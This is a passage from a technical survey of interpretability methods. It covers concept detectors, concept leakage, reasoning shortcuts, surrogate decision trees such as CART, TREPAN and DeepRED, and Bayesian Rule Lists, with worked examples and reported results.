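$$\mathrm{sim}(\hat c)\;\ge\;\mathrm{sim}(c^*)-2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here *ĉ* is the label that fits the test images best, and *c*\* is the label that would fit best on all images. With 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, *ĉ* falls short of *c*\* by at most 0.046. Searching through a billion formulas would raise this limit only to 0.070, so by this measure long formulas aren't a serious problem.

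Agreement is a poor measure for rare concepts, however. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, the concept is present in 0.1% of images and the unit is active on 5%. The two agree on 95% of images, mostly because the concept is absent and the unit is inactive, but fewer than 2% of the images that activate the unit contain the concept. Intersection over union avoids this problem, but *n* then counts only the images on which the unit is active or the label applies. With 500 such images and 1,000 labels, the limit is 0.21, about twice the average overlap that Mu and Andreas reached. The label is also guaranteed only to be nearly the best on the list, and even the best may be a poor match for the unit.

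To test stability, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same test images and named the units again with each sample. They added labels to a set, most frequent first, until it covered 95 of the runs. On ResNet-50, a common image classifier, Network Dissection gave fairly stable and concrete names. CLIP-Dissect, which names units by matching images with text, gave more varied ones, including "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues also give a lower bound on the chance that the set contains the right label. The bound assumes that this label is among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a fixed margin. The proof also treats the runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images.

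### Names from vision-language systems

Vision-language systems such as CLIP learn from captioned photographs and can score how well any phrase fits an image. They need no concept labels, so anyone can add a predicate by typing its name. But a high score for "red breast" may come from the rest of the bird, or from the kind of scene where red-breasted birds appear. Saralajew and colleagues cite a test by Jeon and colleagues of bottlenecks built without human concept labels. When the testers deleted the region that was supposed to show the concept, the concept scores kept 87% to 90% of their value.

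Mollapour and colleagues built an audit called ConceptSMILE to check such scores. They tested it on 40 photographs of the retina and three concepts: lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The detectors were MedSAM, which outlines regions in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language system that answered a fixed question about the three concepts. The audit divided each photograph into about seven patches, blacked out 50 different combinations of them, and recorded how each concept's score changed. As in LIME, a simpler model then learned to predict these changes from which patches were blacked out. It accounted for 85% of the variation in MedSAM's scores and 51% in Qwen's. These figures measure how predictable the scores are, but not whether the scores are correct.

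The audit also checked whether a score changed more when the masking removed more of the relevant evidence. For Qwen, the correlation was 0.58 to 0.71 for blood vessels on all four collections of photographs, but only 0.18 to 0.45 for lesions. MedSAM often did better on lesions, but only three of its twelve correlations were statistically significant. Adding the logo of Britain's National Health Service to an image also changed most of MedSAM's explanation for blood vessels. The explanations before and after overlapped by only 0.25 to 0.43, where 1 means no change.

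A detector can therefore be reliable for one predicate and unreliable for another. The audit gives more weight to altered photographs that resemble the original, so its results can also depend on how it measures resemblance. Mollapour and colleagues tried two measures, and on one collection, switching from one to the other cut the measured accuracy of Qwen's explanations for blood vessels from 55% to 5%.

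### Concept leakage

Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes. If two birds score 0.91 and 0.97 for "black wing", both scores count as yes and a reader would see the same predicate for both, but a classifier could use the difference to separate two black-winged species.

Saralajew and colleagues measured leakage in two systems trained on CUB with the original, photograph-level labels. One was a standard concept bottleneck. The other used concept embeddings, which attach a list of numbers to each concept as well as a score. The researchers trained simple linear classifiers to predict the species from parts of each system's output. The table gives the percentage of species the classifiers identified correctly.

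| Information used | Standard bottleneck | Concept embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| The system's own prediction | 58.2 | 67.5 |
| Concept scores | 57.2 | 52.2 |
| Scores rounded to yes or no | 52.1 | 38.8 |
| Lists of numbers behind the concepts | – | 68.6 |

With concept embeddings, much of the information about the species is in the hidden lists. Rounding the scores removes another 13 points, so the decimals also carry information. A logical sentence uses only yes-or-no values, so it would miss a large part of what this system relies on.

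Rounding doesn't eliminate leakage. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the same system on the voted labels, rounding lowered accuracy only from 69.7% to 69.5%. If each species has its own fixed row of yes-or-no answers, that row alone can identify the species.

They also trained classifiers directly on the workers' labels, and the best reached only 37.5%. A model could exceed this figure, because the labels are noisy and an image can show more than they record, but the result suggests that much of the accuracy of concept bottlenecks comes from something other than the labelled concepts. To find the source, Saralajew and colleagues used the voted labels and limited how much of the photograph each concept score could draw on. When the network could use the whole bird, a linear classifier recovered the species from the scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% with patches of 33 by 33 pixels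 and to 16% with patches of 9 by 9. The smaller patches also made the concepts less accurate, and changing the network may have had other effects. Training the 33-pixel version to predict both concepts and species raised species accuracy to 55% but cut concept accuracy from 90% to 71%.

Some leakage may be useful. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga has argued that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a classifier may need information from outside the list to be accurate. Saralajew and colleagues agree, but want to know where that information comes from before anyone credits the accuracy to the concepts. Wrongly crediting the concepts is a more serious problem when the explanation is a logical sentence, because its reader takes the concepts it names to be the reasons for the classification.

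### Reasoning shortcuts

A system can also give correct answers using concepts that don't have their intended meanings. In 2023, Emanuele Marconato and colleagues analysed these "reasoning shortcuts" in systems that combine a neural network with fixed logical rules.

Suppose a network has to read handwritten digits from 0 to 4, and training checks only whether the sums are right. The training examples are 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network could read every 2 as a 3, every 3 as a 2, and every 4 as a 3, which gives 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6. Training would not correct these misreadings, because the sums are still right. Checking the formula would not reveal them either, because the rule for addition is true.

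Bortolotti and colleagues extended this analysis in 2025 to systems that learn the rule as well as the concepts, including concept bottleneck models. They derived conditions that guarantee training produces the right concepts, and found that existing methods often fail to meet these conditions, even with several remedies combined.

The voted labels on CUB allow a similar shortcut, because anything that identifies the species also predicts all of its attributes. Saralajew and colleagues tested for this with the detector that uses 33-by-33 patches, because they could trace each of its scores to an exact place. With voted labels, the strongest patch for a head attribute was near the head 80% of the time, but the strongest patch for a body attribute was near the body only 18% of the time. The detector often used the head, which identifies the species well, as evidence for attributes of the body,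 wings and tail. With photograph-level labels, the figures were 59% for the head and 46% for the body, but still only 8% for the tail and 4% for the legs.

They also blurred the body part that an attribute referred to. In the system with concept embeddings, this lowered the attribute's score by only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, hardly more than blurring a random area did. Yet the predicted species changed in 19% of cases. The prediction therefore depended on a body part that hardly affected the concept score meant to explain that prediction. A reader could not have known this from a rule containing *black_wing*.

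### Expert rules scored by error rates

FLUENT starts from rules that experts have already written. Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, use it to explain photographs of bees. Their rules for two groups are:

- fuzzy_body ∧ ¬dense_hind_leg → bumble bee
- fuzzy_body ∧ dense_hind_leg → hairy leg bee

*dense_hind_leg* means dense hair on the hind legs. A classifier predicts the group, and separate detectors predict the concepts. Since any of them can be wrong, FLUENT first measures how often each one errs on labelled photographs. It then gives every rule *r* a score:

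$$w(r)=P(\hat\ell\mid \ell_r)\sum_{c\,\models\, r}\;\prod_{i\in r}P(\hat c_i\mid c_i)\,P(c_i)$$

*P*(*ℓ̂* | *ℓ*ᵣ) is the probability of the classifier's current output when the bee really belongs to the rule's group. The sum covers every combination *c* of true and false concepts that satisfies the rule. For each concept in the rule, the product multiplies how common its state in *c* is by the probability of the detector's output given that state. FLUENT selects the rule with the highest score.

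Suppose the classifier answers "bumble bee", while the detectors report both a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs. In the bee data, about two-thirds of the photographs have the label for a fuzzy body and one-third have the label for dense hind-leg hair. The error rates here are invented. The classifier answers "bumble bee" for 95% of bumble bees and 4% of hairy leg bees. The fuzzy-body detector finds 97% of fuzzy bodies. The hind-leg detector finds dense hair in 95% of the bees that have it and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. Each rule is true for only one combination of its two concepts, so the sum has a single term:

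- Bumble bee: 0.95 × (0.97 × 0.667) × (0.05 × 0.667) ≈ 0.0205
- Hairy leg bee: 0.04 × (0.97 × 0.667) × (0.95 × 0.333) ≈ 0.0082

FLUENT selects the bumble bee rule, which has about 71% of the combined score, even though the hind-leg detector contradicts it. If the classifier mislabeled 12% of hairy leg bees as bumble bees instead of 4%, the rule for hairy leg bees would have the higher score, about 55%, and FLUENT would use it to explain the answer "bumble bee".

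FLUENT illustrates each literal in the selected rule with a picture. For *fuzzy_body*, it blacks out one patch of the photograph at a time and displays the patch whose removal leaves the lowest detector score. For ¬*dense_hind_leg*, the photograph has no dense hind-leg hair to highlight, so FLUENT finds a similar photograph of a bee that has it and highlights the hair there. Mirhaji and colleagues did not test whether these highlights mark the right places.

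They tested FLUENT with 12 backbones, the pretrained networks that supply image features. Besides the bees, they used artificial images with 16 made-up shapes, three classes and six rules. The table gives percentages for four of the backbones. The last column is the selected rule's fidelity, calculated from how often the rule's class differed from the classifier's.

| Images | Backbone | Classifier correct | Rule's class correct | Fidelity |
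|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | ResNet-50 | 39.0 | 85.3 | 33.3 |
| Artificial | ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.3 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Artificial | ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 99.7 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Artificial | Swin-B | 99.0 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Bees | ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 87.8 | 92.8 |
| Bees | ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.7 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Bees | ViT-B/16 (DINO) | 97.7 | 84.3 | 86.7 |
| Bees | Swin-B | 99.7 | 98.2 | 98.5 |

With ResNet-50 on the artificial images, the rules were far more accurate than the classifier but agreed with it only a third of the time, so they explain it poorly. On the bee photographs, the rules were less accurate than the classifier with all 12 backbones, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. With ConvNeXt V2-L, the classifier was wrong on 2 of the 600 photographs, but FLUENT chose a rule for a different group on 83.

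A model can identify the right class but lead to the wrong rule. Each artificial class has two rules. One version of ConvNeXt identified 94.7% of the classes but led to the correct rule for only 54.0% of the images, because its concept detectors were barely better than chance.

The bee results probably overstate how well the method works. All 600 test photographs were also used to estimate the classifier's error rates. Every bee in a group has the same concept labels, as does every bird in a species after the vote on CUB, so nobody checked whether the hind legs were visible in a given photograph. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the selected rule interprets the predictions in the experts' vocabulary and does not reconstruct how the classifier reached its decision.

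## Decision trees and rules copied from trained networks

Detectors can turn a photograph into a list of named predicates, but a rule also requires choosing which predicates to use and how to combine them. Decision trees make both choices, either as classifiers that people read directly or as readable copies of a neural network.

### How CART grows a tree

CART, the algorithm in Breiman and colleagues' *Classification and Regression Trees*, starts with all the training examples in one group. It splits the group in two with a yes-or-no test, then splits each new group in the same way. To compare tests, it can use the Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed a group is:

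$$G=1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

Here *p*ₖ is the share of the group in class *k*. A group with only one class has an impurity of 0, and an even mix of two classes has an impurity of 0.5. CART tries every available test and keeps the one that gives the two new groups the lowest average impurity, weighted by their sizes.

Of the ten invented photographs in the earlier table, four show grosbeaks and six show other birds, so the impurity is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Testing for a multicoloured breast puts six photographs in one group, three of them grosbeaks (impurity 0.5), and four in the other, one of them a grosbeak (0.375). The average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.45. Testing for a solid belly also gives 0.45. If CART breaks the tie in favour of the breast and then tests the belly of the birds that pass, the result is this tree:

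- Multicoloured breast?
  - No: other
  - Yes: solid belly?
    - Yes: other
    - No: grosbeak

CART could also test the belly of the birds with plain breasts. This would lower the impurity of that group from 0.375 to 0.333, but the majority in both new groups would still be "other". A tree that keeps splitting in this way ends up memorising its training examples, including any wrong labels. Breiman and colleagues therefore grow a tree that is too large and then prune it to minimise this cost:

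$$R_\alpha(T)=R(T)+\alpha\,|T|$$

*R*(*T*) is the share of training examples that the tree gets wrong, |*T*| is its number of leaves, and α is a penalty per leaf, chosen by testing the pruned trees on examples held back from training. The extra belly test corrects no mistakes and adds a leaf, so pruning removes it whenever α is positive. The tree above gets three photographs wrong and has three leaves, so its penalized error is 0.3 + 3α. A single leaf that always answers "other" gets four wrong, for a penalized error of 0.4 + α. Pruning therefore keeps the tree only if α is below 0.05.

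CART never revises an earlier split, so it can miss a test that is useless alone but decisive in combination with another. Finding the best whole tree is much harder. *Surrogate Graph Partitioning for Spatial Prediction* (2025) cites a 1976 proof by Hyafil and Rivest that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Exact algorithms exist, but most practical tools choose one split at a time.

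Small changes in the data can also produce a different tree. If photograph 6 is missing, the breast test scores better, by 0.433 to 0.481, and the pruned tree labels every bird with a multicoloured breast a grosbeak. If photograph 10 is missing instead, the belly test scores better by the same margin, and the tree doesn't use the breast. Removing one photograph in ten is a large change, but the same thing can happen in a large dataset whenever two tests are almost equally good.

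### Paths as rules

Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a conjunction of conditions, and *ReasonX* (2026) uses the path that an input follows as the explanation of its prediction. The grosbeak tree has three paths:

- multicoloured_breast ∧ ¬solid_belly → grosbeak
- multicoloured_breast ∧ solid_belly → other
- ¬multicoloured_breast → other

Exactly one of these rules applies to any bird. Joining the paths that end in the same class with OR gives a formula in disjunctive normal form for that class:

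other ↔ (multicoloured_breast ∧ solid_belly) ∨ ¬multicoloured_breast

The translation is exact, but a path can contain conditions that the prediction doesn't need. The bird in photograph 6 has a multicoloured breast and a solid belly, and its path to "other" includes both conditions. The solid belly is enough, because the tree also classifies every bird with a plain breast as "other". The formula shortens to solid_belly ∨ ¬multicoloured_breast. The longer version is misleading because it presents the multicoloured breast as a reason against "grosbeak", when in the tree it is evidence for "grosbeak".

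*On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) gives a quick way to find redundant conditions. The method removes one condition from a path and checks whether the remaining ones still contradict every path to a different class. If they do, the removed condition is redundant. In the grosbeak tree, the only path to a different class requires a belly that isn't solid, which contradicts *solid_belly*, so *multicoloured_breast* can be removed.

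They applied this test to trees that two widely used tools had learned from public datasets. On average, 32% of the paths in one tool's trees and 47% in the other's contained redundant conditions. Shortening the paths took a fraction of a second per tree on average. Leo Breiman, first author of the CART book, had written in 2001 that "on interpretability, trees rate an A+".

A path in a decision tree can include conditions that its prediction doesn't need, and a better learning algorithm wouldn't solve this problem. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) gives the example of the formula x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ … ∨ xₘ, which is true if at least one of its *m* symbols is true. Any tree for it has to test the symbols one after another, stopping at the first that is true. The longest path to "true" therefore contains *m* − 1 false symbols and one true one, although the true one is sufficient.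 The paper also reports redundant conditions in 55% to 75% of the paths in published trees from algorithms that search for the smallest accurate tree. In one path with five conditions, two were enough to determine the prediction.

### Training a tree on a network's answers

Training a decision tree is a way of lifting, in the loose sense, when the training labels are another classifier's outputs, but not when the tree is simply learned from labelled photographs. Researchers call a tree trained on another classifier's outputs a surrogate.

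With the invented classifier's answers on the ten photographs as labels, the belly test separates the two classes and the impurity falls from 0.48 to 0, so CART stops after one split. The resulting surrogate is the shorter of the two rules compared earlier, "grosbeak if and only if the belly is not solid", which matches the classifier on all ten photographs. The tree learned from the true species gives the longer rule, which disagrees with the classifier on photograph 10.

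A tree or rule list can have high overall fidelity but match the network poorly on the inputs where users most need an explanation. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting rule lists from networks, also reports fidelity for just the inputs that the network gets wrong, since people often use explanations to find mistakes. The grosbeak tree matches all six of the classifier's correct answers but only three of its four mistakes.

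### TREPAN

In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, which can query the network while it grows the tree. An ordinary tree has few examples left near the bottom, so its last splits are often poor. TREPAN generates artificial inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path so far and uses the network to classify them, until it has at least 1,000 examples for each split.

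TREPAN also chooses where to grow the tree next. For each leaf *n*, it calculates:

$$f(n)=\mathrm{reach}(n)\times\big(1-\mathrm{fidelity}(n)\big)$$

Reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the leaf. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and matches the network on 90% of them scores 0.04. A leaf that receives 10% of inputs and matches the network on half of them scores 0.05, so TREPAN would split it first. TREPAN stops growing the tree at a size limit, which was 15 tests in the experiments.

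Each test can combine several conditions in an *m*-of-*n* expression, which is true when at least *m* of its *n* conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, ¬b, c} means (a ∧ ¬b) ∨ (a ∧ c) ∨ (¬b ∧ c). This keeps the tree small, but the equivalent formula using only ∧, ∨ and ¬ can be much longer. A test that requires at least five of ten conditions becomes 252 conjunctions in disjunctive normal form.

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a CART-like algorithm that learned directly from the true labels. Accuracy and fidelity in the table are percentages on test examples. The last two columns give the average numbers of tests in the TREPAN trees and of conditions in those tests.

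| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 71.0 | 81.8 | 94.1 | 11.8 | 20.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6 | 84.4 | 87.6 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 23.8 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 90.3 | 91.4 | 92.4 | 10.0 | 36.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 95.9 | 11.2 | 20.8 |

On all four tasks, the tree copied from the network was more accurate than the tree learned from the data, though for promoters the difference was not statistically significant. For protein-coding DNA, it was also far smaller than C4.5's tree, which had 155 tests. But the promoter tree's predictions differed from its network's on one example in seven. Another weakness is that TREPAN creates artificial inputs by drawing each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so it can query the network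 on combinations that never occur, such as male and pregnant.

In TREPAN, the number of queries is set by hand. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) presents TREPAC, which calculates how many examples and tests it needs for a PAC guarantee, meaning that the tree is probably an approximately correct copy of the classifier. The paper uses TREPAC to study gender bias in BERT-based language models.

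### CRED and DeepRED

TREPAN uses only the network's answers. CRED, which Sato and Tsukimoto published in 2001, also uses the values inside the network. It works on networks with one hidden layer, a set of units between the inputs and the output. CRED first grows a tree that predicts the output from the hidden units, which might yield this rule:

h₂ > 0.5 ∧ h₁ ≤ 0.6 → class 1

It then grows another tree for each condition in the rule, to predict from the inputs whether the condition holds. In an example from Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, in *DeepRED*, the tree for h₂ > 0.5 has three paths:

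- i₀ > 0.5 → h₂ > 0.5
- i₀ ≤ 0.5 ∧ i₁ = a → h₂ > 0.5
- i₀ ≤ 0.5 ∧ i₁ = b → h₂ > 0.5

CRED replaces each condition on a hidden unit with the paths that lead to it, so the final rules contain conditions on inputs only. If the tree for h₁ ≤ 0.6 also had three paths, the single rule for class 1 could become nine. Some of the conditions would be redundant. For example, i₁ is either a or c, and h₂ is low only when i₀ ≤ 0.5 and i₁ = c, so i₁ = a is enough to ensure that h₂ is high.

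In 2016, Zilke and colleagues extended the method to deeper networks with DeepRED, which explains the output in terms of the last hidden layer, that layer in terms of the one before it, and so on back to the inputs. It then merges the rules one layer at a time, deleting contradictions and repetitions. The number of rules can multiply at every layer. Of 141 runs on five small networks, 65 ran out of memory or exceeded a 24-hour limit. For a network that recognised the handwritten digit 1, only 4 of 21 runs finished, all after Zilke and colleagues had removed inputs the network didn't need. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a successor, REM-D, which saves memory by merging rules as soon as it extracts them. REM-D also produced smaller rule sets with higher fidelity than DeepRED did.

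DeepRED did best on a parity problem, in which the answer is "yes" if an odd number of eight inputs are on. Splitting on any single input leaves "yes" and "no" cases evenly mixed in both groups, so an algorithm that chooses one split at a time has no basis for preferring one split over another. C4.5, trained on the network's answers, never did better than chance on new inputs. DeepRED reached a fidelity of 100% when given 150 of the 256 possible inputs. However, Zilke and colleagues had built this network by hand, with layers that shrink from eight units to four and then two, so its structure broke the problem into easy steps. On an artificial problem that suits decision trees, C4.5 gave shorter rules than DeepRED and matched the network more closely.

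The perfect copy of the parity network had 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. No shorter set of IF-THEN rules over those inputs could copy the network exactly, although the English sentence "an odd number of inputs are on" describes the same function.

### NeuroRule

Evolutionary search can produce rules without building a tree. *NeuroRule* (Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen, 2026) starts with 100 rule sets and improves them over 200 generations by recombining the better ones and making random changes. The main objective is fidelity, the share of training inputs on which a rule set gives the same answer as the network. An optional second objective is to use as few conditions as possible. With both objectives, the search keeps a range of rule sets that balance fidelity and length differently.

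The rules look like paths from a decision tree, but several can apply to the same patient, and each adds a weight to the class it supports. The class with the highest total becomes the answer, and patients to whom no rule applies get a default answer. A patient can therefore satisfy "IF … THEN disease" and still get the answer "healthy" because other rules outweigh it. Such a rule is not a logical implication, so it is not a sufficient reason on its own. A condition can also compare two features or raise one to a power, which makes rule sets more flexible but harder to read.

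Kodavanti and colleagues tested NeuroRule on three medical datasets, using networks with 48 hidden units. They trained each network on patients with mid-range measurements and kept those with extreme values for a separate test. The table gives average results over ten runs for the version with both objectives, when the middle group contained 80% of the data. Accuracy is in percent.

| Dataset | Conditions | Network, middle | Rules, middle | Network, extremes | Rules, extremes |
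|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1.5 | 100.0 | 94.7 | 75.9 | 92.5 |
| Heart disease | 7.0 | 88.8 | 89.3 | 77.7 | 84.8 |
| Diabetes | 5.8 | 74.9 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 69.8 |

Without the second objective, the same three cases needed 39 to 132 conditions, so most of those conditions added little accuracy. As with TREPAN, rules copied from the network were often more accurate than rules learned from the true labels. When accuracy was the only objective, the copied rules did better in seven of nine comparisons on the middle groups and eight of nine on the extremes. Kodavanti and colleagues suggest that the network smooths out errors in the labels.

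These results are better evidence that the rules classify well than that they explain the networks, because Kodavanti and colleagues report the rules' accuracy and not their fidelity. Their figures do put some limits on fidelity. The breast cancer network was right about every patient in the middle group, so the rules' accuracy on that group, 94.7%, is also their fidelity. On the extremes, the rules were right 16.6 percentage points more often than the network, so they must have disagreed with it on at least that share of patients, and their fidelity was at most 83.4%. A doctor who used these rules to learn why the network fails on unusual patients would find that the rules gave the correct answer in many of the cases the network got wrong. The paper also doesn't show any of the rule sets that evolved from the networks.

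In another experiment, Kodavanti and colleagues assumed the original training data were no longer available. They created artificial patients by drawing a random value for each feature between its known minimum and maximum, and labelled them with the network's answers. Rules evolved from these patients were 0.7 to 7.5 percentage points less accurate on the middle groups than rules evolved from real patients. Kodavanti and colleagues attribute the loss to the rules copying the network's errors in regions where it had little training data. An explanation of the network should copy its errors, so the drop in accuracy doesn't show that these rules are worse explanations.

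### Size and fidelity in recent surrogate trees

Other researchers still use ordinary decision trees as surrogates. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) describes training a shallow tree on the predictions of a classifier that labels nodes in a graph, then grouping the tree's leaves into one formula per class. Shallow trees are easy to read, but imitating a complicated classifier often requires a deeper tree.

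In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to copy a neural network that decides how to reconnect parts of a power grid. The tree had 100 leaves, and some paths contained 18 tests. It matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations. A forest of 100 trees, with 190,628 nodes in total, matched it in only 63.3%, so a larger surrogate isn't always more faithful. They suspect that the forest averaged over inconsistent labels, because they had drawn the training actions at random from the network's probabilities.

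In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), the trees had about 1,800 tests each at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20. Trees of that size are too large for a person to understand as a whole, but they were built so that software could verify the behaviour of the copied policies.

The size of a tree also depends on the features it can test. A quadratic equation ax² + bx + c = 0 has real solutions when b² is at least 4ac. A tree that tests a, b and c one at a time can only approximate this curved boundary with many small steps. In *On the Limits of Interpretable Machine Learning in Quintic Root Classification* (2026), a tree given the ratio b²/ac as a feature classified every equation correctly and learned a threshold close to 4. The researchers supplied the ratio that made this short rule possible,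 just as someone has to supply the concept *multicoloured_breast* for photographs.

All these fidelity figures come from samples of inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts them with exact equivalence, where the surrogate and the classifier agree on every possible input. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer showed how to turn a forest into the smallest single tree that always gives the same output, although finding that tree is NP-hard. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025) presents RENTT, which converts neural networks into trees.

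If a network's hidden units replace negative numbers with zero, as NeuroRule's do, a decision tree can reproduce the network exactly by testing whether each unit's input is positive. With 48 units, there are up to 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) combinations of answers, though many can never occur. Each test compares a weighted sum of many features with a threshold, so a path through the tree would be a list of inequalities with no named concepts.

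## Rule lists learned by Bayesian inference

CART settles each split before it considers the next, so a poor early split stays in the tree. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable Classifiers Using Rules and Bayesian Analysis*, compared whole sets of rules instead. Their method, Bayesian Rule Lists, arranges the rules in order, as in this example about the passengers of the Titanic:

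- IF male and adult, THEN the chance of survival is 21%
- ELSE IF in third class, THEN 44%
- ELSE IF in first class, THEN 96%
- ELSE 88%

A reader goes down the list and stops at the first condition that fits the passenger. Many such lists are possible, and the method gives each one a posterior probability. It starts from a prior that favours short lists and adjusts it according to how well each list fits the training data.

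### How the method scores a list

A data-mining algorithm first collects the combinations of features that occur frequently. In a study of strokes, Letham and colleagues set a minimum frequency of 10% and allowed at most two features per condition. The 4,148 features form about 8.6 million pairs, but only about 2,200 candidate conditions remained. A rare feature can't appear in a rule list, even if it is decisive. The algorithm also looked only for features that are present, so "diabetes and heart disease" could become a condition but "no diabetes" could not.

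The prior depends on two numbers that the user chooses, λ for the length of the list and η for the length of the rules. If a list has *m* rules and rule *j* combines *c*ⱼ features, then:

$$p(m)\propto\frac{\lambda^m}{m!},\qquad p(c_j)\propto\frac{\eta^{c_j}}{c_j!}$$

The number of rules and the number of features per rule both have Poisson priors, truncated to exclude impossible values such as a rule with no features. Under these priors, a list has on average about λ rules with about η features each. All unused conditions with the same number of features are equally likely. For predicting strokes, Letham and colleagues chose λ = 3 and η = 1. With a limit of two features, a rule then has one feature with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3.

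To measure fit, the method assigns each patient to the first rule that applies. Suppose rule *j* receives *s*ⱼ patients who had a stroke and *h*ⱼ who did not, with *j* = 0 for the final ELSE. The probability of the observed outcomes is:

$$p(\text{outcomes}\mid\text{list})=\prod_{j}\frac{s_j!\;h_j!}{(s_j+h_j+1)!}$$

This is the Dirichlet-multinomial likelihood for two classes, with every level of risk assumed equally likely in advance. A rule that receives four patients with the same outcome contributes 1/5, while a rule that receives two of each contributes 1/30. The likelihood is therefore higher when the rules separate the classes.

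The risk printed beside a rule is (*s*ⱼ + 1)/(*s*ⱼ + *h*ⱼ + 2). The added numbers are pseudocounts, which have the same effect as adding one imaginary patient with a stroke and one without. In an invented example, if a rule received 400 patients and 95 of them had a stroke, the estimated risk would be 96/402, or 23.9%, almost the same as the raw share of 23.8%. If it received four patients and three had a stroke, the estimate would be 4/6, or 67%, well below the raw share of 75%.

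The posterior for the ten invented bird photographs can be calculated by hand. Suppose λ is 1 and the only candidate conditions are *solid_belly* and *multicoloured_breast*, which allow five possible lists. The list with no rules puts all four grosbeaks and six other birds in one group, giving a likelihood of 4! × 6!/11! = 1/2,310. The list that tests only for a solid belly puts one grosbeak and three other birds in one group, and three grosbeaks and three others in the other, giving a likelihood of 1/20 × 1/140 = 1/2,800. Its prior is half that of the list with no rules, because two one-rule lists share the probability of that length. The table gives the posterior probabilities in percent, first with the true species as labels and then with the invented classifier's answers.

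| List | True species | Classifier's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 44.7 | 2.1 |
| Solid belly | 18.4 | 70.6 |
| Multicoloured breast | 18.4 | 2.9 |
| Solid belly, then multicoloured breast | 10.8 | 20.6 |
| Multicoloured breast, then solid belly | 7.7 | 3.7 |

Ten photographs are too few to justify any rule about the true species, so the empty list is the most probable. For the classifier's answers, the list that uses the belly has most of the probability, because the belly alone matches every answer.

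With 2,200 conditions there are about 10²⁰ lists of six rules, so Letham and colleagues sampled them. Their program starts from a random list and repeatedly proposes moving, adding or removing a rule. It tends to accept changes that raise the posterior probability and sometimes accepts changes that lower it. The acceptance rates are chosen so that the program eventually visits each list in proportion to its posterior probability. They ran the program three times from different starting points, discarded the first half of each run, and checked that the three runs agreed.

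To show the result to a doctor, Letham and colleagues have to choose one list. They calculate the average list length and rule length in the sample, then choose the most probable list close to both averages. They restrict the choice this way because the most probable list overall may be unusually short. Long lists are far more numerous, so each has a smaller share of the prior.

### What each ELSE adds

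One of the stroke lists estimates the risk within a year for patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat:

1. IF paralysed on one side and over 60, THEN the risk is 58.9%
2. ELSE IF cerebrovascular disorder, THEN 47.8%
3. ELSE IF an earlier mini-stroke, THEN 23.8%
4. ELSE IF a narrowed carotid artery without infarction, THEN 15.8%
5. ELSE IF altered consciousness and over 60, THEN 16.0%
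6. ELSE IF aged 70 or under, THEN 4.6%
7. ELSE 8.7%

Rule 4 applies only to patients who fail the first three conditions. Written out in full, it becomes:

∀x (¬(paralysed(x) ∧ over_60(x)) ∧ ¬cerebrovascular(x) ∧ ¬mini_stroke(x) ∧ narrow_carotid(x) → risk_15.8(x))

In general, if *a*ᵢ is the condition printed in rule *i*, the actual condition of rule *k* is:

$$\neg a_1\wedge\neg a_2\wedge\dots\wedge\neg a_{k-1}\wedge a_k$$

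Each rule applies only to cases that no earlier rule covers, so the further down a rule is, the more unstated conditions it has. Read alone, rule 6 gives everyone aged 70 or under a risk of 4.6%, but an earlier rule gives a 65-year-old who is paralysed on one side a risk of 58.9%. Letham and colleagues overlook these conditions themselves when they explain the Titanic list by saying that a passenger is more likely to die than survive because of being in third class. The third-class rule covers only women and children, because the first rule covers all adult men.

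The then-parts are also risks, not classes. If the stroke list were turned into a yes-or-no formula with a cut-off of 50%, only rule 1 would predict a stroke. The other six lines would all predict no stroke, which would hide the difference between a risk of 47.8% and one of 4.6%.

### Results on tic-tac-toe and strokes

Letham and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover known rule lists. They generated outcomes from random five-rule lists, and the sampled lists came closer to the true ones as the number of examples rose from 100 to 5,000.

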